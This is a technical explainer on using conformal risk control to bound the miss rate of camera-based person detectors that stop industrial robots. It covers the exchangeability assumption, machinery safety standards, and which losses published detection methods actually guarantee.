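# Conformal guarantees on the miss rate of person detectors, and the exchangeability assumption behind them

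## Person detectors as safety functions, and what a guarantee on misses would be for

A person detector is a trained neural network that takes in an image and returns boxes around the people in it, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Several research groups want to use these networks to stop industrial machines when somebody comes too close, where the worst error is to overlook a person. Conformal risk control, a statistical method from the field of conformal prediction, uses a set of labelled images to set the detector so that the expected share of people it overlooks stays within a limit the user fixes in advance. The guarantee is a mathematical theorem and requires no knowledge of how the network works. It does require the labelled images and the images met in use to resemble each other in a precise sense, called exchangeability, and images from a working factory may not meet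 that condition.

Most factories keep people and robots apart with cages or light barriers, or run the robots well below their top speed. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues argue in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026) that these measures often restrict the machines too much. A light barrier trips when anything crosses the beam, so a driverless cart carrying parts stops the robot just as a worker would. A camera with a learned detector could tell the two apart. Kurzidem's institute, Fraunhofer IKS in Munich, and a sister institute are building a prototype for a production cell. They hope it will let the robot run faster and adjust its speed to the people around it.

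### A robot cell with one camera

An example is a robot arm in a production hall, with a monitored zone around it. A single ceiling camera films the zone at 10 frames per second, and the detector processes each frame separately. If it finds a person inside the zone, the controller stops the arm. Otherwise, the arm carries on. Workers walk in and out as their job requires, sometimes carrying a toolbox or a carton. Driverless carts also pass through, and the arm should keep working when they do.

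The cell is a simplified version of the one in Kurzidem and colleagues' laboratory. Theirs has three ceiling cameras at different angles, so that one captures what another cannot, and a conventional motion-detection algorithm as a fallback. Using one camera and one network makes it easier to see what a guarantee about the network is worth by itself.

How early the robot must stop depends mostly on geometry. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, covers a similar arrangement in which a protective device above a robot watches a volume of space. It assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. In its worked example, the whole system takes 0.3 seconds to respond, during which a person covers 48 centimetres. The calculation then adds the reach of an outstretched arm, an allowance for position error and the size of the smallest object that the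 device reliably detects. For a device that can detect a body but not an arm, the edge of the zone is 1.58 metres from the space the robot can reach.

At 10 frames per second, the same walker covers 16 centimetres between frames, so a single missed detection does little harm. During three misses in a row, the walker covers as much floor as during the entire response time, and after ten the walker has crossed the full 1.58 metres with the arm still moving. The DGUV sum allows for a body that is only partly inside the zone, but has no term for a body in plain view that the device fails to recognise.

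### Boxes, scores and the threshold

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes how most detectors produce their output. The network first generates a large number of scored candidate boxes, many of them overlapping. Non-maximum suppression removes the near-duplicates, and a confidence threshold then discards every remaining box whose score falls below it. The threshold is a single number that the engineer can change without retraining the network.

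Suppose three things are in view of the ceiling camera. A worker standing upright gets a box with a score of 0.94, a second worker crouching to tie a shoe gets 0.31, and a jacket over the back of a chair gets 0.38. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector accepts only the first box and misses the crouching worker. A miss, or false negative, is a person who is present but for whom the detector returns no accepted box. With the threshold at 0.3, the detector accepts all three boxes, and the jacket becomes a false alarm. No threshold accepts both workers and rejects the jacket, because the jacket scores higher than the crouching worker. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and the number of extra false alarms for each miss avoided depends on the network and the scene.

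A detector's scores are generally not probabilities, so boxes with a score of 0.9 do not necessarily contain a person nine times out of ten. An engineer who picks a threshold of 0.5 because it sounds like even odds is therefore picking an arbitrary number. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of run-time safety checks, lists overconfidence among the basic difficulties with neural networks. A network can give a high score to a wrong output, so the scores alone are not a reliable warning of failure.

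Misses also tend to cluster in recognisable situations, and Kurzidem and colleagues found three kinds in their cell. A carton or another object can hide most of a person from the camera. People who bend, crouch or lie on the floor are harder to detect because the usual training images show people walking or standing. Clothing that changes a person's outline, such as a fire protection suit, can also lead to a miss. None of these situations is unusual in a factory, and a worker who crouches beside a robot may be in more danger than one who walks past it.

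False alarms only stop the arm, but they reduce production and also create a safety risk. DGUV warns, in its discussion of badly shaped detection zones, that frequent unwanted stops give workers a reason to tamper with the device. A threshold so low that the arm hardly ever runs would satisfy any limit on misses, but somebody would probably soon switch the system off.

### Why a miss leaves no trace

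The detector in the cell can report either that a person is present or that nobody is. When it misses someone, it gives the same output as it would for an empty cell, so the controller cannot distinguish the two cases. A false alarm visibly stops the arm, and an operator who sees a jacket on a chair knows at once what happened. Most misses, however, end without injury, and the worker walks out again without anything unusual appearing in the log.

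Conventional safety equipment owes much of its reliability to self-tests that find a broken wire or a stuck relay before anyone needs the device. Such tests can also find a dead camera, but they can't detect when the network has misread the picture from a working one. A second, different channel, such as the motion detection that Kurzidem and colleagues added, helps to some extent, because a disagreement between the two channels is a sign that one of them is wrong. It reveals an error only when the second channel is right, though, and both channels may miss a person who stands still.

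To count misses, someone has to mark where the people were in recorded images, which takes labour and normally happens before the system goes into service. An operator therefore has to infer the miss rate in service from those recordings, and conformal methods are one way to do this with a stated error limit.

### Performance levels and failures per hour

Once the detector decides whether the arm stops, it is part of a safety function, which in machinery means a function of the control system that reduces a risk to people. The central standard for such functions is ISO 13849-1, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023). It grades a control system's ability to perform a safety function into five performance levels (PL), from a, the least demanding, to e. The grades are based on the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function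 unable to protect anyone, so the arm does not stop when it should.

A second standard, IEC 62061, covers the same subject but states its targets as safety integrity levels (SILs), according to a comparison by the German industry association ZVEI. The SIL scale comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Each SIL, like each PL, corresponds to a range of PFH, so the two can be treated here as scales for the same quantity.

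The required performance level (PL) comes from the machine's risk assessment, unless a standard for that type of machine already prescribes it. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019) explains the usual procedure, a decision tree based on how bad the injury would be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. For the cell with one camera, the injury counts as serious because an industrial arm can maim or kill. Exposure counts as frequent if people enter more than once every fifteen minutes, and here they do. The tree then leads to PL d if a worker who sees the arm coming can usually step clear, and to PL e if there is scarcely any chance of that. ISO concedes that different assessors will reach different results because the criteria are partly subjective.

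If the safety function must meet PL d, its probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) must be between one in ten million and one in a million, according to Hauke and colleagues. Even at the upper limit, a cell running continuously would have one dangerous failure about every 114 years on average. The limit applies to the complete chain from sensor to motor, and designers add up the contributions of its parts, so the camera and network must share it with the logic and the drive.

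The arithmetic was developed for components that wear out or break, but when the network overlooks the crouching worker, every part is working. It would probably miss the same worker in the same pose again tomorrow. Safety engineers call such a fault systematic, meaning that its cause lies in the design and only a change to the design removes it. The standards deal with systematic faults mainly through rules about how to develop and test a system. Hauke and colleagues say that good failure figures are of no benefit if the designer has neglected these rules.

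### What a conformal guarantee offers

Those development rules hardly exist yet for learned components. Kurzidem and colleagues report that the machinery standards apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software but give little guidance on meeting them, and that a dedicated technical specification is still in preparation. Ferreira and colleagues give three underlying reasons: the network learned from examples, so nobody specified what it should do in each case; its inner workings are opaque; and possible images are too varied for exhaustive testing. Theory has been of limited help so far. Andéol and colleagues judge that the mathematical bounds on how well networks generalise are often too loose for industrial requirements.

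Someone still has to approve these systems. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. A European Parliament summary lists safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning among the products for which the regulation requires third-party assessment. It is debatable whether that wording covers a network that no longer changes after delivery, but the assessor faces much the same difficulty either way.

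A conformal method takes a trained detector, a set of labelled calibration images that were not used to train it, and a limit set by the user, usually written as alpha, on the expected fraction of people missed in a new image. It returns a confidence threshold that meets this limit. Conformal risk control chooses the highest threshold at which the average fraction missed on the calibration images, after a small correction, is at most alpha.

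The theorem appeals to assessors because it assumes so little. It is "distribution-free", meaning that nobody has to know how the images or the scores are distributed, and it holds for a calibration set of limited size, whereas many statistical results hold only as the amount of data approaches infinity. It also holds for any kind of network, so a poor detector gets the same guarantee as a good one but raises more false alarms. The assessor can therefore examine the calibration images instead of the network, checking where they came from, who labelled them, and whether they show the cell as it will really be. People with factory experience can judge these things, but not several million network weights. The approach is already spreading to other camera alarms. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), for example, applies it to the miss rate of a fire alarm.

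The one substantial assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally probable, so the new image can't be systematically different from the rest. Shuffled photographs from a single collection satisfy this. In the robot cell, however, the calibration images might date from March and the new image from a dark afternoon in November, after the company has issued new overalls. Consecutive frames also show the same person in nearly the same pose, so a thousand frames may contain only a handful of different people. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a review of conformal methods for object detection, and every study in that review assumes exchangeable calibration and test images. It is therefore unclear whether the guarantee holds in a working factory, where nobody shuffles the images.

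Even if the guarantee holds, it may not limit the right quantity. According to the same review, some conformal methods for detectors calibrate the size of the boxes and not the confidence threshold, and these can leave people the detector never found out of the count. Methods that do count misses bound an average per image, but the risk assessment for the cell calls for a frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The camera delivers 36,000 images in that hour, perhaps most of them of an empty floor. A detector could stay within a miss budget of one in a hundred if it lost each visitor only for an occasional single frame, during which the visitor moves 16 centimetres. It could also stay within that budget if it found ninety-nine visitors in every frame and never detected the hundredth, who crosses the whole zone while the arm keeps moving.

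## How conformal risk control sets the threshold

Conformal risk control (CRC) generalises split conformal prediction, an older method that already gives a threshold for the robot cell if every calibration image shows exactly one person. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) credits the split variant to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The split variant saves computation by training the model on one part of the data and calibrating it on another.

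### The rank argument

Suppose the engineer has 19 labelled images from the cell, each showing one person, and records each person's score. This is the highest score of any box that fits the person, or zero if no box does. A twentieth image then shows a new person. The detector treats every image the same way, so if the twenty images are exchangeable, every ordering of their scores is equally likely, a step that *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains. The new person's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the twenty, from lowest to highest.

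If the engineer sets the threshold at the lowest of the 19 calibration scores, the detector misses the new person only when the new score is the lowest of all 20. The probability of that is 1 in 20, or 5%.

Given n calibration scores and a maximum allowed miss rate alpha, the engineer sorts the scores and sets the threshold to the k-th lowest, where k is alpha times (n+1), rounded down. A new score falls below the threshold with probability at most k/(n+1), which is at most alpha. This bound still holds when scores tie, because a box that scores exactly the threshold is accepted. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the network is.

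*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* applies this rule to two public detectors. In its simplest version, an image's score is the highest score of any box in it, and only images containing fire or smoke are used for calibration. The study split 4,306 images at random into two halves, set the threshold on one half, counted misses on the other, and repeated this 200 times. At the usual threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4%. With the allowed miss rate set at 5%, the median calibrated thresholds were 0.277 and 0.420, and the average miss rates were 4.8% and 4.9%. The average miss rates were just as close to the allowed rate when it was set at 10% and 1%. But random halves of one collection are exchangeable by construction, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic and does not test whether a fire next year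 will resemble the collection.

### From ranks to average losses

The rank-based method handles errors that either happen or don't, but missing one of three people in an image is a partial error. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to any loss that has a maximum value and never rises as the settings become more cautious. For a person detector, the natural loss is the fraction of people missed in an image, and lowering the threshold makes the detector more cautious.

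Write R(t) for the mean loss over the n calibration images at threshold t, and B for the largest value the loss can take. The rule selects the highest threshold t for which

n/(n+1) × R(t) + B/(n+1) ≤ alpha.

If no threshold satisfies the inequality, the rule falls back on the most cautious setting available. The left-hand side is simpler than it looks. It adds up the losses on the n calibration images, adds one further loss of the worst possible size, and divides the total by n+1. The extra loss stands in for the new image, whose true loss nobody knows yet. (Papers on the subject usually write the rule with a parameter lambda that grows with caution. For a detector, lambda is one minus the threshold, so their smallest lambda is the highest threshold here.)

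Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the selected threshold gives an expected loss of at most alpha on the new image.

### Why the bound holds

The proof uses an ideal threshold, defined as the highest one at which the average loss over all n+1 images, including the new one, is at most alpha. We can't compute this threshold in practice because the new image has no label. The threshold depends only on which n+1 images are in the collection, not on their order. Under exchangeability, the new image is equally likely to be any one of them, so its expected loss at the ideal threshold is the average loss of the whole collection, which is at most alpha by definition.

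The engineer's threshold is computed in the same way as the ideal one, except that the rule uses B in place of the new image's true loss. The true loss cannot exceed B, so any threshold that passes with B in the sum also passes with the true loss. The engineer's threshold is therefore never higher than the ideal one. Since the loss never rises as the threshold falls, the new image's loss at the engineer's threshold is no greater than at the ideal threshold, so its expected value is also at most alpha.

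This argument relies on exchangeability in only one step, where the new image is equally likely to take any place in the collection. The rest is arithmetic that holds for any set of images. If an engineer has chosen a suitable loss and followed the rule but the guarantee still fails in a factory, the exchangeability assumption must be false there.

### An example with 999 images

Suppose the engineer collects 999 images with one person in each and accepts a miss budget of 5%. The loss on an image is 1 if the detector misses the person and 0 otherwise, so the maximum loss B is 1. The rule requires the number of misses plus one, divided by 1,000, to be at most 0.05, so the detector may miss at most 49 of the 999 people. The engineer chooses the highest threshold that meets this limit.

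If no two scores are equal, the threshold is the 50th-lowest score, because 49 people score below it. Split conformal prediction gives the same threshold, since 5% of 1,000 is 50. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the two methods coincide for every loss that is either 0 or 1. The new person's score is equally likely to take any of 1,000 places in the ranking. It falls below the threshold in 50 of them, so the probability of a miss is exactly 5%.

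In this example the correction changes nothing, because 5% of 999 is 49.95 and the plain average would also allow 49 misses. The correction matters when the sample is small. With 20 images, the plain average would allow one miss and put the threshold at the second-lowest score. A new person's score falls below that threshold with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the 5% limit. The corrected rule allows no misses, which lowers the probability to 1/21, or 4.8%.

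The correction also keeps the expected loss close to the budget, alpha. If the images are independent draws from one distribution, and the loss has zero probability of jumping at any threshold fixed in advance, then the expected loss is at least alpha minus 2B/(n+1). For 999 images and a budget of 5%, the expected loss is between 4.8% and 5%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on losses that are fractions. In one experiment, a network marked polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the expected loss, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. In another experiment, a network listed the kinds of object in everyday photographs. With 4,000 calibration images, the average loss was 9.96%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage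 point. Many individual splits must therefore have had losses slightly above 10%. The theorem allows this because it bounds the expected loss.

### What the theorem requires

**A bounded loss.** The rule uses B, the upper limit of the loss, in place of the unknown loss. For a fraction of people missed, B is 1. An engineer might prefer a loss that counts a missed person within the arm's reach ten times. B would then be 10, and with 999 images the correction would rise from 0.1 to 1 percentage point. A loss with no upper limit, such as the monetary cost of an injury, would make the correction infinite.

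**Conformal risk control needs a loss that never rises as the threshold falls.** Misses meet this condition almost automatically. A lower threshold admits more boxes and removes none, so a person already detected stays detected. Non-maximum suppression, which deletes near-duplicate boxes, usually preserves this property because it works through boxes from highest score to lowest, so a weak box cannot displace a stronger one. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* relies on this to run the detector once and try all thresholds on the saved boxes.

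The monotonicity condition can fail once the loss also measures how well a box covers the person. Calibration then requires matching boxes to people, and Andéol and colleagues found that this matching can make the loss rise as the threshold falls. A newly admitted box can replace the one previously matched to a person but cover that person less well. In most of their experiments, the losses were still close to monotone.

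Conformal risk control requires the loss at the most cautious setting to be at most the budget, alpha, on every image. Real detectors violate this if that setting is only a very low score threshold, because they return no box at any score for some people. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, which used a score floor of 0.001, between 11% and 18% of the objects in road scenes were never detected, so no threshold could have met a budget of 5%. The same problem occurred on a smaller scale in the fire study, where the worst misses shown, including a tiny fire on the horizon and a faint plume in haze, had no box even at 0.001.

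The remedy is to add one more setting below all the thresholds, at which the arm stops whatever the detector returns. If the loss records whether the arm stopped for the person, this setting has zero loss and the theorem applies again. Suppose the detector has no box at all for 30 of the 999 people. The rule allows 49 misses, so it still finds an ordinary threshold, but that threshold can miss only 19 more people. If the detector has no box for 60 people, the rule selects the setting that always stops the arm, so the guarantee still holds but the engineer needs another detector.

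The miss-rate budget alpha must be at least B/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration images and B is the largest possible loss on one image. Below that, the correction term B/(n+1) alone exceeds the budget, even if the detector finds everyone in the calibration set. With B = 1, a budget of 5% requires at least 19 images and a budget of 1% at least 99. At these minimum sizes, a threshold meets the budget only if the detector misses no one in the calibration set.

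The procedure also requires that the calibration images play no part in training the detector, and that the engineer fix alpha before looking at them. Andéol and colleagues warn against choosing alpha afterwards, which would be tempting once the engineer can see the false alarms at each value. The training images may come from anywhere. A detector trained on street photographs can get a valid threshold for the robot cell, provided that the calibration images come from the cell.

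### When the loss can rise

An engineer may want a single loss that penalizes both missed people and needless stops. Lowering the threshold then reduces the loss from missed people but increases the loss from needless stops, so the proof fails at the step that compares the engineer's threshold with the ideal one.

When the loss is not monotone, the expected loss can far exceed the budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed an example in which the rule picks a bad setting by luck. A small version has 19 calibration images, a budget of 5%, and 100 settings that each have a true error rate of 20%, with errors that are independent from one setting to the next. A hundred-and-first setting, the most cautious, makes no errors. A bad setting passes the rule only if it makes no error on all 19 images, which has a probability of about 1.4%. Among 100 such settings, at least one passes with a probability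 of about 77%, and the rule stops at the first that does. The expected loss is therefore about 15%, three times the budget. This can't happen with a monotone loss, because the losses at different settings are linked and the search doesn't get 100 independent chances to pass a bad setting.

The 2022 paper already included one repair, which is to replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any lower one. The new loss is monotone, so the theorem applies, but a single range of low thresholds with high loss keeps the new loss high at every threshold above it.

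Two papers from 2026 leave the loss unchanged and examine how far its expected value can exceed alpha. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, assume that the engineer chooses among m candidate thresholds and that the images are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. In return, the most cautious setting has to meet the budget only on average, not on every image. They prove that the expected loss is at most alpha plus an excess term that grows with the square root of log(m)/n, and that no better rate is possible in general for this rule.

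For a loss between 0 and 1 and 100 candidate thresholds, the excess is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration images, 1.8 with 10,000 and 0.56 with 100,000. An engineer can restore the original guarantee by subtracting the excess from the budget before applying the rule. This would reduce a 5% budget to 3.2% with 10,000 images and leave nothing with 1,000.

Aldirawi and colleagues also tried their correction on an object detector, with a realistic loss that penalized both missed objects and returning too many boxes. The budget was 0.33 and the calibration set had 2,500 images. Over 3,000 random splits, the uncorrected rule had an average loss close to the budget, roughly as the original theorem would have guaranteed, and exceeded the budget in about 48% of the splits. The corrected rule exceeded it in about 1%, but raised the number of boxes per image from 5.1 to 8.7. The worst-case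 repair from 2022 exceeded it in 2% and returned 12.6 boxes per image. The corrected rule's result is encouraging but does not illustrate its exact guarantee, because the most cautious setting had an average loss of about 0.32, which is above the reduced budget.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead bases the guarantee on the stability of the selection rule, meaning how much the average loss can grow when the rule chooses a threshold without seeing one of the n+1 images, compared with a reference rule that sees them all. If the growth is at most beta and the reference rule keeps the expected loss within alpha minus beta, the real rule keeps it within alpha. For monotone losses beta is zero, which gives the original theorem as a special case. For arbitrary bounded losses on a grid of settings, beta shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n.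 It shrinks as one over n if the loss changes smoothly and the average loss crosses alpha steeply and only once. In practice the engineer would often have to estimate beta by resampling the calibration data, and the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that estimate. In the object-detection test by Aldirawi and colleagues, a correction of this kind hardly changed the results, with 45% of splits above the budget.

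For the robot cell, the simplest option is to leave false alarms out of the loss. The fraction of people missed is monotone in the threshold, so the full theorem holds with a few hundred images, and the engineer can measure false alarms separately at the resulting threshold.

### Calibrating only on dangerous cases

Most frames from the ceiling camera may show an empty floor, where there is nobody to miss. If the engineer includes these frames in the calibration with a loss of zero, they lower the average loss. Suppose only 999 of 9,990 images show a person. With a budget of 5%, the rule would allow 498 misses, which is about half the people.

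Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, avoid this by calibrating only on dangerous cases. Their main example is a system that warns a driver when another vehicle is about to come too close. A prediction program forecasts how the traffic will move, and from the forecast the system computes a safety score, essentially the distance to the nearest vehicle. A recorded case counts as dangerous if the true distance later fell below a limit. The algorithm has four steps:

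1. Keep only the recorded cases that turned out to be dangerous, and call their number M.
2. Compute the predicted safety score of each.
3. For a new case, count how many of the M cases have a lower score than the new one, breaking ties at random. Add one and divide by M+1.
4. Issue a warning if the result is at most 1 minus epsilon, where epsilon is a small number that the user sets.

The system therefore gives no warning only when the new case looks safer than nearly all the recorded dangerous ones. Luo and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that the probability of no warning in a dangerous case is at most epsilon + 1/(1+M). The proof again uses the rank argument that, if the new case is dangerous, its score is equally likely to take any of the M+1 places among the dangerous scores.

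To meet a target of 5%, the user subtracts 1/(1+M) from the target and sets epsilon to what remains. With 30 dangerous examples, 1/31 is 3.2 percentage points, which leaves 1.8 for epsilon. The system is then silent only if the new case scores safer than all 30, so the true probability of a missed danger is 1/31. With 19 examples or fewer nothing remains for epsilon, and the system warns every time. (Luo and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the false alarms of any such system when data are scarce.)

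They tested the method on two sets of driving recordings, nuScenes (952 scenes from Boston and Singapore) and a larger set from Lyft (about 16,000 scenes). To keep the examples exchangeable, they drew a single trajectory from each scene. The calibration sets contained only about 50 to 70 dangerous examples. Averaged over 100 random splits, the share of dangerous cases without a warning always stayed within the bound and within one or two percentage points of the target. On nuScenes, well below 1% of the safe cases triggered false alarms.

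On the Lyft data, with epsilon at 6%, Luo and colleagues report a variance between splits of 0.0014, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. They describe this variation as very low, but a single split could easily have shown a miss rate of 2% or 10%. Some of the spread comes from the limited number of dangerous cases in each test set.

A second experiment used a robot gripper and treated failed grasps as the dangerous cases. At an epsilon of 5%, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the good grasps. At an epsilon of 10%, it missed 10% of the failures and raised false alarms on 4% of the good grasps. When Luo and colleagues replaced the network's score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the system raised false alarms on 90 to 95% of the good grasps.

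For the cell, a dangerous case would be an image with a person in the zone. The number of empty images then makes no difference, which Luo and colleagues confirmed by deleting safe examples from their calibration data. An engineer can therefore ask coworkers to walk through the zone for an afternoon instead of waiting for visitors. The mix of people and postures still matters, because exchangeability must hold among the dangerous cases. If the volunteers all walk upright, the threshold may not suit people in other postures.

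### What happens offline and what remains at run time

The engineer sets the threshold before the cell goes into service, starting by running the detector once over the calibration images and saving every box that scores above a very low cutoff. A program then matches the boxes to the labelled people, computes the loss at each candidate threshold, and selects one. For *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a single detector pass over 5,000 photographs took 390 seconds on a laptop, and the threshold calculations in its weather experiments took minutes.

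In service, the controller uses only one number from the calibration, the threshold. Ten times a second, it compares the score of each box with this threshold, say 0.277, and otherwise works like an ordinary detector. The method of Luo and colleagues also reduces to a single threshold, because counting the lower scores in a fixed list is equivalent, apart from ties, to comparing the new score with one entry in the list. An assessor can check the calibration on paper and then verify that the correct threshold is installed.

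However, the threshold applies only to the detector it was calibrated for. If the supplier retrains the network or changes how it removes duplicate boxes, the scores change and the engineer has to calibrate again. The threshold also doesn't adjust when the hall gets darker. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) describes the original form of conformal prediction, in which the true answer arrives after every prediction and is added to the data for the next one. The robot cell gets no such answers, because nothing records the people its detector misses.

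## What the guarantee counts as a miss

Conformal risk control bounds whatever loss the engineer chooses. Two detectors can therefore both have a "guaranteed miss rate of at most 5%" and protect people to very different degrees. Published methods for object detectors use several losses, and some do not penalize the detector for a person it never finds.

A single frame from the robot cell shows how the losses differ. One worker stands in the open, and the box around them scores 0.91. A second worker is behind a carton with only head and shoulders showing, and their box scores 0.12. A jacket on a chair at the far side of the image scores 0.38. With the threshold at 0.3, the detector accepts the boxes around the first worker and the jacket but misses the second worker.

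| Loss | Value for this frame |
|---|---|
| Coverage: share of detected people who stick out of their boxes | 0 |
| Enlarged boxes: share of all people not inside the enlarged boxes | 1/2, or 0 with a margin of 300 pixels |
| Box count: 1 if there are fewer boxes than people | 0 |
| Matched fraction: share of people without a box of their own | 1/2 |
| Anyone missed: 1 if at least one person has no box | 1 |
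| Alarm: 1 if people are present and there is no box at all | 0 |

### Coverage of people already detected

Early applications of conformal prediction to detectors dealt with the position of the boxes. *Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees* (De Grancey, Adam et al., 2022) considers pedestrians seen from a vehicle. Its method measures how far each pedestrian's labelled box extends beyond the detector's box, and takes a high quantile of these distances as a margin. In use, the method enlarges every detected box by that margin. A pedestrian counts as covered if the enlarged box contains the whole labelled box. According to *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti et al., 2026), De Grancey's group compared margins calculated per side, per box and per image, and concluded that the first two suited pedestrians better.

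The per-side and per-box versions are calibrated on pairs of boxes, one labelled and one predicted, so they leave out any pedestrian for whom the detector returned nothing. The guarantee is therefore only that at least 90% (say) of the people the detector has found are entirely inside their boxes. In the example frame, the worker in the open is covered, but the worker behind the carton is not counted.

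*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) measures coverage only on the signals that the detector found. The raw boxes entirely covered 10.6% of those signals, and adding a fixed margin in pixels, calibrated for a target of 90%, raised this to 92.1%. If a person detector finds 60% of the people and covers 90% of those, it has covered only 54% of everyone present. The paper warns that a detector that misses many objects gains little from the procedure.

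*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to objects that the detector finds but misclassifies. The method first computes a set of plausible classes for each box, then chooses the margin to suit that set. The guarantee therefore still covers a worker whom the network mistakes for a cyclist, but not a worker it fails to detect. On COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, the boxes covered 88% of the detected objects against a target of 90%, according to the review in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions* (Mukama, 2024) lists the restriction to detected objects as a limitation of a related method.

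A margin of this kind could help the robot cell estimate how close a detected person is to the arm, but it gives no information about the miss rate.

### Enlarged boxes at a fixed threshold

The loss can include missed objects if calibration works on whole images. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) did this for railway signals in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, using 3,414 frames from videos of 41 journeys on French lines. They fixed the confidence threshold at 0.3 and calibrated only the margin added to the boxes. Their main loss was the fraction of signals in an image that the enlarged boxes together do not entirely cover.

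A missed signal now counts, but the only remedy is to enlarge the other boxes until they cover it. Suppose both workers in the example frame have labelled boxes 60 pixels wide and 180 high, at the same height in the image, with a gap of 240 pixels between them. The first worker's box needs a margin of 300 pixels on each side to cover the second worker, which makes it 660 pixels wide and 780 high, taller than a 720-pixel image. The loss falls to zero, but the box gives the controller only the information that somebody is somewhere in half of the picture.

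With a loss limit of 10%, 1,914 calibration images and 1,500 test images, the method failed for two of the three pretrained detectors. YOLOv5m and DETR-ResNet50 returned no boxes on too many images that contained signals. Those images had no boxes to enlarge, so their loss stayed at 1 whatever the margin. Only DiffusionDet could meet the limit, and its boxes grew on average to 3.2 times their original width and height.

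After fine-tuning on 1,414 of the railway images, the two other detectors could meet the budget, but YOLOv5m's boxes had to grow by a factor of 13. When the calibration covered only detected signals, the same fine-tuned YOLOv5m had needed a factor of only 1.33, the smallest of all. It returned few boxes but placed them accurately, so counting misses moved it from apparent best detector to worst.

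Relaxing the loss makes the boxes smaller. When the loss was the uncovered share of each signal's area, DiffusionDet's boxes grew by a factor of only 1.6. An image-wise method from de Grancey's group, which requires the boxes to cover at least 75% of the objects in an image, needed a factor of 9.8. Under that requirement, the boxes must cover both workers in an image with two, but can leave out one in an image with four.

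### Counting boxes

In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol and colleagues introduce sequential conformal risk control (SeqCRC), which also calibrates the confidence threshold. The first step sets this threshold using a loss based on the number of boxes. The second sets the margin around the accepted boxes and, separately, the set of classes for each box.

SeqCRC calibrates the threshold first and then the margin, using the same images for both. The margin therefore depends on a threshold that already depends on those images, which the ordinary proof does not cover. To handle this, SeqCRC computes two thresholds. The detector uses the lower one in service, which includes the worst-case loss for the new image, as in the ordinary rule. SeqCRC calibrates the margin with the slightly higher one, which leaves that loss out. The ideal threshold from the proof always lies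 between the two, so the margin is large enough.

The strict version of the first loss is 1 if the detector returns fewer boxes than there are objects, and 0 otherwise. The lenient version is the shortfall divided by the number of objects, so two boxes for three people give a loss of one third. Andéol and colleagues would have preferred a loss that keeps the number of boxes close to the number of objects, but that loss would rise again as the threshold fell.

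Neither version depends on where the boxes are. The example frame has two people and two boxes, so the loss is zero even though one of the boxes is around a jacket. The loss would also be zero if that box were a second one around the first worker. One photograph in the SeqCRC paper shows two zebras with a box each and a third box around the pair. The third box would offset a missed zebra elsewhere in the picture.

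The experiments used 5,000 COCO photographs, half for calibration and half for testing. With the average loss in the first step limited to 2%, the detector DETR kept an average of 26.4 boxes per image under the strict loss and 18.9 under the lenient one. The average test losses were 1.9% and 1.8%, so the guarantee held for both.

A software fault showed how little the position of the boxes matters to the first step. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* repeated part of the experiment with another detector, YOLOv8x, and found that the official code misplaced boxes when it processed several images at once. With eight images at a time, the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 100, fell from 45.1 to 10.7 because many boxes landed far from the objects. On a subset of 600 images, the number of boxes the first step kept hardly changed, from 11.1 to 11.5 per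 image, but the average enlargement from the second step's margins rose from 1.24 to 4.70.

SeqCRC includes the worker behind the carton in its second step. This step assigns every labelled person to the nearest accepted box, even if it belongs to somebody else, and counts a loss if the enlarged box does not cover them. The loss has a separate budget, set at 5% in these experiments. The first step's 2% budget does not limit the share of people missed, and a missed person covered by a neighbour's enlarged box does not count towards the 5%.

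Andéol and colleagues say that they did not need to consider location in the first step because, with their detectors and data, the most confident boxes usually lie close to real objects. They add that this may not hold for other detectors or data. In an appendix, they propose losses that require a box near each object, but they leave most of these untested.

### Matching each person to a box

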